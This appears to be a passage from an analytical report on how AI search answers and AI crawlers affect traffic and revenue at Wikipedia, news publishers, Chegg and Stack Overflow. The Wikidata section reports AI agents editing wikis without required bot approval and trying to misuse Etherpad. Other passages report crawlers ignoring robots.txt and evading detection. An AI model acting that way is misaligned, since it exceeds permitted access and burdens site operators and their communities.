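PPC Land suggests that the effect grew between the two Ahrefs studies. It may have, but Google also changed the rest of its results page during that time, and people became more used to chatbots. Google has criticised outside studies for including traffic changes that began before its AI features arrived. That is a fair objection to any before-and-after comparison, and the problem can't be fully ruled out with Ahrefs' data. The experiment avoids it because both groups used Google in the same weeks.

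### Seer's falling click-through rate

Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, reported an even larger drop in a 2025 study of 3,119 informational searches for 42 organisations, described in MediaPost's *Google AI Overviews Drive CTRs Down*. Seer found that the click-through rate had fallen 61% since mid-2024 on searches with Overviews and 41% on searches without them. If the rate on searches with Overviews would otherwise also have fallen 41%, Overviews account for a further drop of about a third.

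A click-through rate can also fall without anyone losing a visit, if a site appears in more searches and gets the same number of clicks. Seer Interactive's *AIO Impact on Google CTR* (2026) found this in its own data for brands that Overviews cited:

| 2025 | Impressions | Clicks | Click-through rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | 15.8 million | 398,798 | 2.52% |
| October | 33.1 million | 400,271 | 1.21% |
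| November | 39.5 million | 301,783 | 0.76% |

The brands' click-through rate halved in October, although their clicks rose slightly. In November, their clicks fell by a quarter. Over the two months, the click-through rate fell 70% and clicks fell 24%.

Seer had expected the decline to continue, but the click-through rate on searches with Overviews rose from 1.3% in December to 2.4% in February 2026. Some of these changes may come from how Seer labeled its data. It checked which searches had Overviews at the end of the period and applied those labels to every earlier month, so some of the searches it counted as having Overviews in January 2025 may not have had them then.

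Seer also found that brands cited in an Overview got more than twice as many clicks per impression as brands that were left out. The citations may not have caused this difference, though marketers often use it to argue for trying to get cited. Google may cite pages that already rank higher or belong to better-known companies, which would attract more clicks anyway. Even the cited brands got 38% fewer clicks per impression than brands did on informational searches without an Overview.

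### Google's claim that total clicks are stable

Reid (2025), in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*, said that total unpaid clicks from Google to websites were "relatively stable" compared with a year earlier, and that Google was sending slightly more quality clicks, meaning those where people don't quickly go back. She gave no figures for either claim. She said that Overviews lead people to search more, and that they see more links when they do. She acknowledged that some sites were losing traffic while others, such as forums and video sites, gained.

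Stable total clicks would be consistent with the experiment. If Overviews reduce clicks per search by 16% and the number of searches grows by 19%, the total stays about the same. Websites would still get fewer clicks than the same searches would have produced without Overviews.

The remaining disagreement is over whether Overviews caused the extra searches. To make up for the clicks that Overviews take from websites, people who saw them would have had to search about 19% more than people who didn't. The experiment's best estimate is 5%, though its margin of error is too wide to exclude 19%, and it couldn't measure whether Overviews bring new users to Google over several years. But participants without Overviews made more clicks to outside websites in total, so the available evidence is against Google's claim.

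Independent estimates also make it harder to believe that clicks have stayed stable, at least in the United States. Tech Newsday's *Google searches without clicks reach 68% as AI features expand* (2026) reports research by SparkToro, a marketing software company, based on Similarweb's data. In early 2026, 68% of American Google searches ended without a click, up from 60% in 2024. Total searches would have had to grow by about a quarter for the number ending in a click to stay the same. These figures cover a later period than Reid's and include clicks on ads and Google's own services, so they don't directly refute her claim.

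In August 2026, Google's Nick Fox said that AI features in Search were sending websites "billions of clicks" every week. TechWyse points out that Google gives its daily total for all of Search only in billions, so nobody outside Google can work out what share comes from AI. Fox's figure also includes clicks that people might have made on ordinary results without an AI answer.

Site owners have been able to see their AI clicks in Search Console since 1 December 2026. Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*, reports Google's claim that half of the sites that appear in its AI features every day have a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall, but most of the sites he checked did not. Southern (2026), in *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR*, reports a check of ten sites whose combined rate in AI features was less than half their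 rate in web search. Both samples are small, and Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad*, found that owners reported results ranging from worse rates to better ones.

Even complete data of this kind would not settle the argument, because Search Console can't count people who read an answer and never clicked. To learn more, one site opted out of Google's AI features. *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026) reports that clicks on the site's ordinary listings may also have risen during the test. If that rise was real, the site would have received some of the estimated 21% even without the AI features. But Google could still show Overviews based on other sites, so the test cannot measure what the site would gain if Overviews disappeared.

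## Wikipedia: crawler load and lost readers

Wikipedia is useful for studying how crawlers and AI answers affect a single site. Its licence lets anyone copy the text for free if they credit the source, so there is little dispute over permission. It carries no advertising, so when it loses readers it loses possible editors and donors rather than ad revenue. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia and its sister projects, also publishes monthly figures on how many readers each article gets from search engines.

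Wikipedia isn't a typical publisher. AI summaries can answer the same kind of factual questions that Wikipedia does, which should reduce its readership, but Google's summaries also cite it often. Pew Research Center found that links to Wikipedia were somewhat more common in AI summaries than in ordinary search results.

### Rare pages and the cache

In April 2025, Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto reported in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* that the bandwidth used to download images, videos and other media from the Wikimedia Foundation's sites had grown 50% since January 2024. They attributed the growth largely to programs that scrape Wikimedia Commons, a library of 144 million freely licensed files, to train AI models. Bots also made at least 65% of the most resource-intensive requests to the Foundation's sites, but accounted for only about 35% of page views.

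The difference comes from caching. The Foundation has two main data centers and five smaller caching centers, according to Petrillo and Müller's *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*. When someone opens an article that nobody nearby has read for a while, a main data center supplies the page, and the nearest caching center keeps a copy for the next reader. If a million people read about the same celebrity in a day, nearly all of them get a stored copy. A crawler that opens a million different articles will mostly request pages that no cache holds, such as entries on small villages and little-known beetles, so the main data centers have to supply almost all of them.

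The engineers noticed this while moving their systems. Only a fraction of the resource-intensive requests came from visitors that ran the JavaScript code in web pages, as a normal browser does. A bot that imitates a browser well enough would pass this check, which is one reason to treat 65% as a minimum.

Heavy crawling also leaves less room for surges of human readers. When former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, his English article received more than 2.8 million views in a day, which the servers could handle. But many people also played a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan, and network traffic doubled. A few of Wikimedia's internet connections filled up for about an hour, and some readers had to wait for pages to load. Mueller and colleagues argue that crawlers had already used up much of the spare capacity.

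Some of the crawling may have been the Foundation's fault. HaeB, a contributor to The Signpost, Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, pointed out in a comment on the article that AI developers can download Wikipedia's text in bulk files called dumps, which spares the servers millions of requests. But no public dump of Commons media had existed for over a decade. The Foundation's rules limit robots to 25 megabits per second when downloading media. If the average file is 4 megabytes (an assumed figure), copying all 144 million files at that speed would take almost six years, which gives companies that want the files sooner a reason to break the rules.

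Mueller replied that dumps of Commons might help researchers but might not satisfy companies, which tend to want one tool that works on every site. Crawlers were also scraping text that the Foundation already offered in bulk. Petrillo and Müller add that several teams at one large company may collect the same data, and that the company doesn't always know how much traffic it sends. Some crawlers ignore robots.txt or get around limits on their speed.

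### AI agents and the Wikidata outage

The Foundation's latest complaint, in October 2026, was about AI agents, which carry out a series of steps online without a person directing each one. According to InternetUA's *Wikimedia звинуватила AI-агентів OpenAI у мільйонах запитів до своїх платформ* (2026), the Foundation said agents it links to OpenAI had crawled millions of pages and sent millions of requests to its public APIs, which programs use to fetch data. Most of this activity involved Commons and Wikidata, a free database of facts.

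The agents also sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service, which the Foundation considers one possible contributor to a partial outage of that service in May. A few million requests add little traffic to sites that serve about 25 billion page views a month, but the server may have to search a large part of the database to answer a single query.

Some agents edited the wikis without the approval that Wikimedia's communities require for bots. Most of their edits were tests in areas that ordinary readers don't see. Other agents tried and failed to use Etherpad, a public note-taking tool, to fetch data from other websites.

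### Strain at open-source projects

Smaller non-commercial sites have the same problem and fewer engineers to deal with it. Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025) describes SourceHut, which hosts code for open-source projects. Its founder, Drew DeVault, complained in March 2025 that crawlers were ignoring robots.txt and opening every page of every project's history. A long history can produce a huge number of dynamic pages, so caching helps even less than it does at Wikipedia.

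DeVault said the requests came from tens of thousands of network addresses, each making no more than one request in any period he measured. Limiting requests per address can't stop a crawler like that. He was spending 20% to 100% of his working time each week on the problem. For a small organisation, those lost hours can matter more than the bandwidth bill.

The Foundation reports similar crawling of its developers' tools, including its bug tracker and code review site. These pages were probably not built for heavy traffic, because few people outside the projects have reason to read them.

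### English articles compared with German and French ones

Google introduced AI Overviews in different countries at different times, and Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan used this to test whether AI answers take readers away from Wikipedia. Americans began seeing the overviews by default in May 2024, but Google didn't start introducing them in the European Union until early 2025. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, while most readers of the German and French editions live in Europe.

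The study uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. It matched 499,927 English articles with their German versions and 530,873 with their French versions, then counted monthly visits from search engines between December 2023 and December 2024. Comparing articles on the same subject helps to remove the effect of changes in public interest. For example, searches for a film released worldwide should rise in all three languages.

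The averages in the August 2026 version of the paper are enough to reproduce its main result:

| Monthly search visits per article | Dec 2023–Apr 2024 | May–Dec 2024 | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (matched with German) | 4,222 | 3,559 | 84.3% |
| German | 624 | 557 | 89.2% |
| English (matched with French) | 4,305 | 3,625 | 84.2% |
| French | 578 | 511 | 88.5% |

English Wikipedia articles kept 84.3% of their visits, while German ones kept 89.2%. English articles therefore had 5.45% fewer visits than they would have had at the German rate. Measured against French articles, the shortfall was 4.82%. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate the loss at about 100 million visits a month.

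The table also shows that search visits to the German articles fell by almost 11%, even though Overviews were not shown by default. Most of the fall in English visits therefore probably had other causes, such as the time of year. The months before the launch were mainly winter and spring, and the months after it included the summer. The comparison removes seasonal changes only if they are proportionally the same in each language. Chatbots could also distort the result if Americans took them up faster than Germans and French people. The English and European figures moved closely together before May 2024, which is reassuring, but five months is a short period to check.

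### Why the estimate fell from 15% to 5%

An earlier version of the paper compared daily page views of 52,262 English articles with those of the same articles in Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese, and found that English views had fallen by about 15%. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) gave the newer figure of about 5% in September.

The two versions use different data, but the choice of calculation matters more. The earlier version compared the number of views lost, while the newer one compares percentages, which is safer when one edition is several times larger than the other. If visits to both English and German articles fell by 10% over the summer for reasons unrelated to Overviews, the average English article would lose 422 monthly visits and the average German one 62. Subtracting one from the other would wrongly attribute 360 of the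 English article's lost visits, or 8.5% of its traffic, to Overviews.

The subtraction method, applied to the newer German comparison, gives a loss of 14%, close to the original estimate. The earlier paper also reports a check using the percentage method, which gave 3.5%. The lower figures are more credible, and the 15% figure is probably about three times too high.

The same correction lowers the estimate of lost advertising revenue. The earlier version estimated that a commercial publisher with Wikipedia's losses would forgo $36 million to $102 million a year in advertising. At the same advertising rates and one page per visit, 100 million visits a month would be worth about $10 million to $29 million a year.

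The earlier version also found larger losses for articles on culture (19.6%) than for those on science, technology and mathematics (7.4%). The same flaw probably affects both figures. It is still plausible that culture articles lost more, since a one-sentence answer is enough for someone looking up an actor's age but may not be for someone trying to understand a proof.

Google disputes the use of referrals as a measure, according to Southern. One limit is that Wikimedia's data combine all search engines and don't record the reader's country, so the study can't isolate Americans who used Google. The data also miss search visits that arrive without a Referer header. These gaps would produce a false drop in referrals only if they changed for English Wikipedia around May 2024 and not for the German or French editions. Otherwise, including readers who never saw an AI Overview makes the measured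 effect smaller.

### How a 38% loss can become 5%

The 38% fall in clicks in the first draft of Agarwal and Sen's experiment covers only searches that triggered an Overview, whereas Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan averaged over all search visits to English Wikipedia, most of them from people who had not seen one. A rough calculation connects the two:

fall in search visits = American share × Google's share × share of searches with an Overview × fall on those searches

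The American share is about 40% and Google's is about 90%. If 37% of the relevant searches showed an Overview, the result is 0.40 × 0.90 × 0.37 × 0.38, or about 5%.

But 37% looks high for 2024. Pew found Overviews on 18% of all searches in March 2025, and at that rate the formula gives a fall of about 2.5%. Searches that lead to Wikipedia may trigger Overviews more often than most. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found them on 13.7% of trending searches in March and April 2026, but on 64.7% of those phrased as questions. Google also extended Overviews to other countries during 2024, so some readers of English Wikipedia outside the United States saw them. The 5% may also include losses that Overviews didn't cause.

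Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan suggest other reasons for the difference. Wikipedia may lose fewer clicks than other publishers, and the experiment's volunteers were relatively active and knowledgeable internet users. The two results are compatible, but other publishers can't safely apply either rate to their own traffic.

### Bots that looked like readers

In May 2025, Wikipedia seemed to be gaining readers, many of them in Brazil. heise online's *Wikipedia* reports that the Foundation found that much of the extra traffic in May and June came from bots that imitated people well enough to get past its detection systems. The Foundation improved those systems and recounted the traffic from March to August.

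After the recount, human page views were about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024. Search Engine Journal's *Wikipedia Traffic Down As AI Answers Rise* quotes this figure from Marshall Miller, a senior product director at the Foundation, who thinks AI search and social media contributed to the fall. Without the recount, page views from disguised bots would have been counted as human and hidden at least part of the fall.

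The recount could also exaggerate the decline. If similar bots escaped detection in 2024 and the Foundation didn't revise that year's figures, it compared a count that excluded these bots with one that included them. Suppose 4 of every 100 "human" views in 2024 came from undetected bots. A drop from 100 to 92 would then be a drop from 96 to 92 in views by real people, or about 4%. The 8% figure is good evidence that readership wasn't growing, but weaker evidence of how fast it was shrinking.

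Outside estimates don't settle whether AI has reduced Wikipedia's readership. DataReportal's *Digital 2025* uses Similarweb data to estimate that Wikipedia's monthly visits fell 22.7% between March 2022 and March 2025. That period began before ChatGPT was released and more than two years before AI Overviews, so the fall can't all be due to AI. An earlier study, described in King's College London's *Fears of Wikipedia's end overblown but challenges remain, warn researchers*, found no drop in use after ChatGPT's launch, though use grew more slowly in languages where ChatGPT was available than in those where it wasn't.

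The Foundation has become more pessimistic. In its draft plan for 2026–27, the Wikimedia Foundation (2026) reported falling page views, fewer referrals from Google and record growth in bot traffic, and called the change "a structural shift".

### Editors and donors

Wikipedia's editors and donors come from its readers. Petrillo and Müller describe a cycle in which some readers start to edit, their edits improve the articles, and better articles attract more readers. An AI answer that uses an article without sending anyone to it breaks the cycle at the first step.

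Some evidence suggests that audience size matters to editors. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study by Zhang and Zhu (2011) of the Chinese government's 2005 block of Chinese Wikipedia. Editors outside mainland China could still use the site, but their contributions fell by about 43%. The block removed a large part of the readership at once, along with many fellow editors, so a gradual loss of 5% of search visits would presumably have a much weaker effect.

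It is also unclear whether the missing readers were likely to contribute. Someone who looks up a date and leaves may be less likely to edit or donate than someone who reads for an hour. If the visits lost to Overviews are mostly quick lookups, Wikipedia could lose 5% of its search visits but a smaller share of its editors and donations. The 8% fall in page views doesn't show whether likely contributors left, because it measures pages viewed rather than people.

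Reddit's experience suggests that AI answers can increase participation on some sites. A 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, also cited by Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, found that both comments and commenters increased in Reddit communities after exposure to Overviews. Google's summaries often link to Reddit, which for many searches rarely ranked near the top of ordinary results. Wikipedia already ranked highly, so it had less to gain.

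### Wikimedia Enterprise

Mueller and colleagues write, "Our content is free, our infrastructure is not." Wikipedia's licence already permits copying, so the Foundation can't charge for permission, but it can charge for delivering the content.

Wikimedia Enterprise, run by a for-profit subsidiary of the Foundation, sells companies access to an API designed for heavy use. *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the internet* (2026) reports that the Foundation charges companies such as Google and Meta and slows down some scrapers. Companies can still use the free dumps or crawl politely, so the paid service has to be more convenient than either. Limits on scrapers make the paid service more attractive, but they can slow down researchers and volunteers too, since Petrillo and Müller say robots are hard to tell apart.

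In April 2025, HaeB could find no paid Enterprise product for the Commons media that AI developers wanted. Mueller said at the time that the Foundation would refer some heavy users to Enterprise and allow others higher limits. If crawler operators switch to the paid service, they should put less load on the public sites and help pay for them.

Because the payments don't replace readers, the Foundation also asks companies to credit Wikipedia and link to the articles they use, whether they got the text from Enterprise, a dump or a crawler. Readers who follow those links can still become editors, although few people click the sources cited in an Overview.

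## News publishers, Chegg and Stack Overflow: from lost visits to lost revenue

Unlike Wikipedia, most commercial publishers lose advertising income when they lose readers. American news sites and the homework-help company Chegg have lost a large share of their visits since 2024, and programmers have almost stopped asking questions on the forum Stack Overflow. The effect on revenue has varied. Chegg's revenue has collapsed, The New York Times's is still growing, and Stack Overflow's rose despite the drop in questions.

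### Visits to American news sites

American visits to top news sites fell 30%, from a peak of about 68 million in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026, according to Similarweb figures published in *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026). *Axios says AI is breaking the link economy* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) puts the number of sites at roughly 100. The visit counts are probably averages, either per site or per day. They can't be monthly totals for the whole group, because The New York Times alone received 406 million American visits in July 2026. The percentage is more useful than the counts, though it is measured from the month of a presidential election, when news sites are unusually busy.

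A longer series shows more clearly what is normal. Tobitt (2026), in *Traffic to 10 biggest US news websites down a third*, used Similarweb data to track visits to the 50 news sites that were biggest in the United States in July 2026. The totals below are hers, but the split between search and other visits is approximate. It applies the average share of visits that came from search (31%, 32% and then 30%) to the whole group, and for 2026 it uses her figure of a 42% fall in search visits since 2024.

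| Monthly visits, billions | July 2023 | July 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From search | 1.24 | 1.57 | 0.91 |
| From elsewhere | 2.76 | 3.33 | 2.19 |
| All visits | 4.0 | 4.9 | 3.1 |

Total visits fell 37% in two years but only a little over 20% in three, because the two-year comparison starts in July 2024, when traffic was unusually high. Media Confidential (2024) notes that the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and Joe Biden's withdrawal from the election both came that month, and that traffic rose at all ten of the biggest sites. Half of the 1.8 billion visits lost since then had been gained in the previous year. Some of that gain may be an artefact of a change to Similarweb's data model in June 2024.

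The change in traffic depends heavily on the starting date. For example, visits to the Associated Press in July 2026 were 41% lower than two years earlier but 28% higher than three years earlier. Tobitt's list also leaves out sites that shrank enough to drop out of the top 50, so the decline among sites that were big in 2023 is probably larger than the list shows.

Smaller publishers seem to have done worse. In *Publishers are losing Google traffic as AI answers replace links*, VandeHei (2026) of Axios cites Chartbeat data in which small publishers lost 60% of their search referrals in two years, medium ones 47% and large ones 22%. Large news sites still get about 30% of their visits from search, so VandeHei's claim that Google has "basically stopped sending people to websites" goes too far, at least for them.

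TechCentral.ie's *British news sites lose 26% of traffic in a year* (2026) reports that none of the top 20 sites gained traffic. Their combined visits fell 8% in the last month alone, so the 26% annual figure would have been noticeably different if measured in another month.

### DMG Media's 89%

DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail and Metro, told the British competition regulator that AI Overviews had cut its click-through rates by as much as 89% in 2025, according to *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). This figure is a worst case and covers only the searches on which it was measured. It does not mean that DMG lost 89% of its readers, though people sometimes quote it that way.

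If one query supplies 2% of the gardening magazine's visits and an Overview cuts clicks from that query by 89%, the magazine loses 1.8% of its visits. It would lose 89% only if all its visits came from search and every query lost the same share of clicks as the worst-hit one. The Daily Mail's American visits fell 44% in the year to July 2025, according to Search Engine Land, and that figure includes every cause of the decline.

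Digital Content Next, a trade association that lobbies for online publishers, surveyed its members about their actual traffic from Google. Abu-Fadel reports that 19 of them lost between 1% and 25% of that traffic in May and June 2025. Even the largest loss is far below 89%, though the survey can't separate the effect of Overviews from that of ranking changes or a slow month for news.

### Other explanations for the fall

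Visits that don't come from search fell by about a fifth between July 2023 and July 2026, nearly as much as search visits, which fell by about a quarter, so AI Overviews aren't the only problem. CNN is an extreme case. Its visits from search fell by 76 million a month between July 2024 and July 2026, but its total visits had already fallen by about 200 million in the first of those two years, so search can't account for most of that loss.

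A fall in social media referrals explains some of the decline, particularly early on. Axios' *Social media traffic to top news sites craters* (2023) reported that referrals from Facebook and X to the biggest news sites had collapsed in the year to October 2023. But total visits then rose by 23% in the year to July 2024, so the lost referrals did not outweigh the extra traffic from a busy news year. The collapse also came too early to be the main reason for the losses since then.

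Some publishers also lost visits because they introduced paywalls. The BBC began charging frequent American readers at the end of June 2025, and PPC Land's *US news website traffic hits 12-month low* reports that the BBC's American visits fell 15% the next month. A paywall can raise income while reducing visits, so visits are a poor measure of how such a publisher is doing.

Readers have also moved to other sites. Visits to Substack, which hosts newsletters by individual writers, rose 179% in three years, and its visits from search almost quadrupled. Google showed AI Overviews for most of that period, so at least some sites gained search traffic despite them. More broadly, Axios' *Web rot rising* (2026) found that sites that have long been at the top of the web lost more than 11% of their traffic in five years, while traffic to the current top 1,000, which includes newer sites, stayed at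 about 300 billion visits a month. Google's Nick Fox told the BBC that "the web is thriving", and that could be true of total traffic even if older publishers are losing visits.

Ranking updates are the hardest cause to test because Google changes its ranking often and doesn't publish each site's gains and losses. These updates should move some sites up and others down, and Yahoo News did gain 7% in search visits in the year to July 2026. But search traffic fell at most of the largest sites, which looks more like a change in how people use search than a change in rankings.

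### How much of the loss AI explains

The field experiment described earlier suggested that AI Overviews remove about 16% of the clicks that websites would otherwise get from Google. If news sites lose clicks at that rate, they would have had about 1.08 billion search visits in July 2026 without Overviews, instead of 0.91 billion. The difference of 170 million visits would account for about a fifth of the fall in monthly visits since July 2023, or a tenth of the fall since July 2024.

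This is only a rough estimate. Google showed Overviews on nearly a quarter of news-related searches in May 2024, compared with 42% of all searches in the experiment, so news sites may have lost less traffic than the average site. Phone users may have lost more clicks than the desktop users in the experiment. The estimate also leaves out people who now ask a chatbot instead of searching or opening a news site. Nobody has measured how many visits are lost that way, and chatbot referrals, which make up 0.4% of the average top-50 site's visits, don't measure it.

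The evidence suggests that AI Overviews caused about a fifth of the three-year decline, and chatbots an unknown amount more. Flynn and Fischer attribute the fall to technology companies shifting people from search and social sites to AI, and say it is driving layoffs and consolidation. They are right that AI has reduced traffic, but their figures can't separate its effect from that of an election campaign ending.

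### Advertising income and subscription income

A publisher that sells advertising loses income as soon as it loses page views. A subscription publisher loses income more slowly, because most of this year's subscribers joined in earlier years. Suppose the gardening magazine has 1,000 subscribers, and each year a fifth of them leave and 200 new readers join. If its visits fall 40%, its advertising income falls 40% at once, and new subscribers fall from 200 to 120 a year. The magazine still has 920 subscribers after one year, a loss of only 8%, but it has about 730 after five years and eventually settles at 600. To avoid this decline, it would have to find another way to recruit readers or persuade more of them to stay.

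The New York Times has managed this so far. Its American visits fell 12%, from 462 million in July 2025 to 406 million a year later. Yet Katz (2026) reports in *New York Times Faces AI Questions as Digital Subscriber Growth Shines* that it added 420,000 digital subscribers in the third quarter of 2026 and that its revenue beat expectations. The company also sells games and recipes, which give people reasons to visit that a news summary can't replace. Similarweb estimates that Google search supplies 35.5% of its traffic, down from 44% three years earlier. Its chief executive, Meredith Kopit Levien, still had to answer questions about the risk from AI, and given the arithmetic above, good subscriber figures may not yet rule that risk out.

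People Inc., which owns People magazine and many recipe and advice sites, depends much more on advertising. It said in late 2025 that Google search had fallen from 54% of its traffic to 24% in two years. Its digital revenue still rose 9% in the third quarter of 2025. It had found readers elsewhere and had other income, including from licences. People magazine's website had 10% more American visits in July 2026 than in July 2023. A small advice site that lost the same share of its search visits would have fewer ways to replace them than People Inc., a large company with famous titles.

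Business Insider, another advertising-funded publisher, laid off about 21% of its staff in May 2025. Its chief executive, Barbara Peng, said the company had to be able to survive extreme drops in traffic that it couldn't control. AI probably contributed, but search traffic to Business Insider and HuffPost had been falling since 2022, and AI Overviews didn't reach the American public until May 2024. Layoffs are also weaker evidence than financial accounts, because managers decide on them for several reasons and may prefer to blame a cause outside the company.

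### Chegg's lost subscribers

Chegg sells students step-by-step answers to homework questions by monthly subscription. For years it relied on students who searched for a question on Google, found it on Chegg and paid to see the solution. Its published accounts link lost visits to lost revenue more directly than any news publisher's do.

Chegg (2025) reported 6.6 million subscribers for 2024, down 14% from the year before. In the last quarter it had 3.6 million, down 21%. (The annual figure is higher because it counts everyone who subscribed at any point in the year.) Revenue then fell much faster:

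| | 2024 | 2025 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $617.6 million | $376.9 million | $46.5 million |
| Change from a year earlier | −14% | −39% | −40% |
| Academic Services | $543.6 million | $308.3 million | $30.0 million |
| Chegg Skilling | $74.0 million | $68.7 million | $16.4 million |

The figures for 2026 come from EconoTimes' *Chegg Projects Fourth-Quarter Revenue of $38 Million to $40 Million* (2026). The midpoint of that forecast is about a quarter of Chegg's revenue in the last three months of 2024.

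Chegg's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to the American financial regulator, says that subscription revenue from Academic Services, its homework business, fell by $223.8 million in 2025. It attributes the fall mainly to "reduced traffic", which led to fewer subscribers. Advertising revenue fell by another $18 million. Chegg received $10.8 million from licensing its content, less than a twentieth of the fall in subscription revenue. It warned investors that the buyers might use that content to train models that compete with Chegg.

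Chegg laid off more than 700 people in 2024 and announced about 640 further job cuts in 2025, which left it with 595 employees at the end of that year. Its net loss shrank from $837.1 million in 2024 to $103.4 million in 2025, but most of the 2024 loss was a $677.2 million write-down of its assets, so the smaller loss doesn't mean that the business recovered.

Chegg's revenue fell so quickly because its customers don't stay for long. Students graduate, and many need help only during a term. If the gardening magazine had to replace 800 of its 1,000 subscribers every year, instead of 200, a 40% fall in new subscribers would leave it with 680 after one year, a loss of 32% instead of 8%.

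### Separating chatbots from AI Overviews

In May 2023 Chegg's chief executive told investors that students' interest in ChatGPT was hurting sign-ups, and the company's shares lost almost half their value in a day. Revenue fell about 7% that year. Google didn't launch AI Overviews until May 2024, so they can't have caused this first decline.

The case against Google depends on the timing of Chegg's traffic losses. Chegg says that Google greatly expanded AI Overviews in August 2024, including on searches for educational questions and solutions. Traffic from non-subscribers was down 8% from a year earlier in the second quarter of 2024, and down 49% in January 2025. The sudden drop fits the expansion of AI Overviews better than it fits students' use of chatbots, which had been growing for two years.

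But the experiment suggests that Overviews probably don't explain the whole 49% drop in January 2025. They cut outside clicks by about 40% on the searches where they appeared. If they appeared on 65% of homework searches, about the rate researchers found for searches phrased as questions in 2026, clicks would fall by 26%. Combined with the earlier 8% decline, this gives a fall of 32%. On these assumptions, Overviews account for about half of the drop. The share would be higher if a finished solution satisfies a student more than a typical Overview satisfies other people, and lower if Google showed fewer Overviews in 2025 than in 2026.

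Chegg's explanations have varied. In February 2025, on the day it announced it was suing Google, it said it would not have needed to consider selling itself if Google hadn't launched AI Overviews. In its annual report a year later, it blamed both Overviews and students' use of chatbots, without saying how much of the loss each caused. In the same report, it explained its job cuts by citing competition and students' adoption of generative AI, but didn't mention Google. In its results for the end of 2025, Chegg (2026) again pointed to "changes in search interfaces".

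Chegg also says in its annual report that its pages had been slipping down Google's rankings, which would have reduced its clicks even on results pages without an Overview. Falling college enrolment, which it lists as a risk too, can explain very little of the 43% fall in its homework revenue in 2025. American colleges lost about 2.8 million undergraduates in the decade and a half after 2010, or roughly 1% a year.

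Chegg's other division, Chegg Skilling, which sells language lessons and workplace training, lost only 7% of its revenue in 2025. Company-wide problems, such as poor management or a weak economy, would have affected both divisions. The comparison is imperfect because Skilling sells partly to employers, who don't find it by searching for homework answers. Still, it suggests that most of the collapse was specific to homework help. Chatbots and AI Overviews are by far the most likely causes, and together they probably explain most of the collapse.

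Chegg tried to sell AI answers itself. It announced a partnership with OpenAI in April 2023 and later built its own models on its archive of solved problems. Chegg conceded in its annual report that this attracted fewer new students than the company had expected. A student who can get a free answer from ChatGPT has little reason to pay for a similar one, even if Chegg's is more accurate.

### Stack Overflow's missing questions

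Programmers asked more than 200,000 questions a month on Stack Overflow at its peak in 2014. The number had fallen to about 109,000 by November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and to fewer than 4,000 by December 2025. Nearly half of the fall came before ChatGPT. By then, users had answered many of the common questions, and volunteer moderators closed new ones that repeated them. Many newcomers also complained that the regulars were unwelcoming.

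Two studies separate ChatGPT's early effect from this older decline. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared Stack Overflow with similar sites in Russian and Chinese, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, because ChatGPT was then poor at mathematics. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen 25% relative to the other sites. The researchers consider this a minimum, since ChatGPT probably reduced activity on those sites too.

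*The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) also found that visits and questions fell at Stack Overflow, especially on subjects that ChatGPT handled well. Reddit's programming communities showed no such decline, perhaps because people go there for company as well as answers. Burtch and colleagues found that newer users accounted for most of the decline at Stack Overflow, whereas del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found similar falls among experienced and inexperienced users.

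No comparable study covers the much larger fall since 2023, and one would now be difficult to do. Good chatbots are available in Russia and China, and they have become very good at mathematics, so the comparison sites are now affected too. The earlier trend gives a cruder estimate. Questions had been declining by about 7% a year before ChatGPT, and at that rate programmers would still have asked roughly 87,000 in December 2025. The difference between that figure and the actual number is about four-fifths of the fall since November 2022. Some of it may have other causes, but the site's older problems had never reduced questions this quickly.

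AI Overviews can't have caused the early losses, because Google hadn't launched them yet. Chatbots could answer programming questions partly because AI developers had trained them on copies of Stack Overflow's posts, which anyone may reuse under an open licence. Blocking crawlers now would not bring those questions back to the site, because the models are already trained on the posts.

Stack Overflow's revenue rose while activity on its forum declined. Prosus, the Dutch technology group that bought the company for $1.8 billion in 2021, reported revenue of about $115 million from it for the year to March 2025, more than in the year ChatGPT appeared. Stack Overflow had cut 28% of its staff in October 2023, and its losses narrowed. Much of its income comes from private question-and-answer software for companies, whose employees discuss code that isn't in any public chatbot's training data. It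 also licenses its archive to AI developers. Users now add few questions to that archive, so it will contain less and less about new programming tools.

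## Blocking AI crawlers and charging them

Most sites, unlike Stack Overflow, have no buyers for their archives. Many publishers first responded to AI crawlers by listing them in robots.txt with a request to stay away, which costs nothing to set up. More recently, Cloudflare and others have built systems that block crawlers or charge them for each page.

### Visits to news sites that blocked OpenAI

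Blocking AI crawlers could make a publisher lose readers if chatbots send people to its site. Zhao and Berman (2026), in *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production*, looked for this effect at 30 large sites, including CNN, The New York Times, the BBC and the Daily Mail. They used archived copies of robots.txt to find the week each site first disallowed one of OpenAI's crawlers. About 80% of the sites did so, starting in mid-2023.

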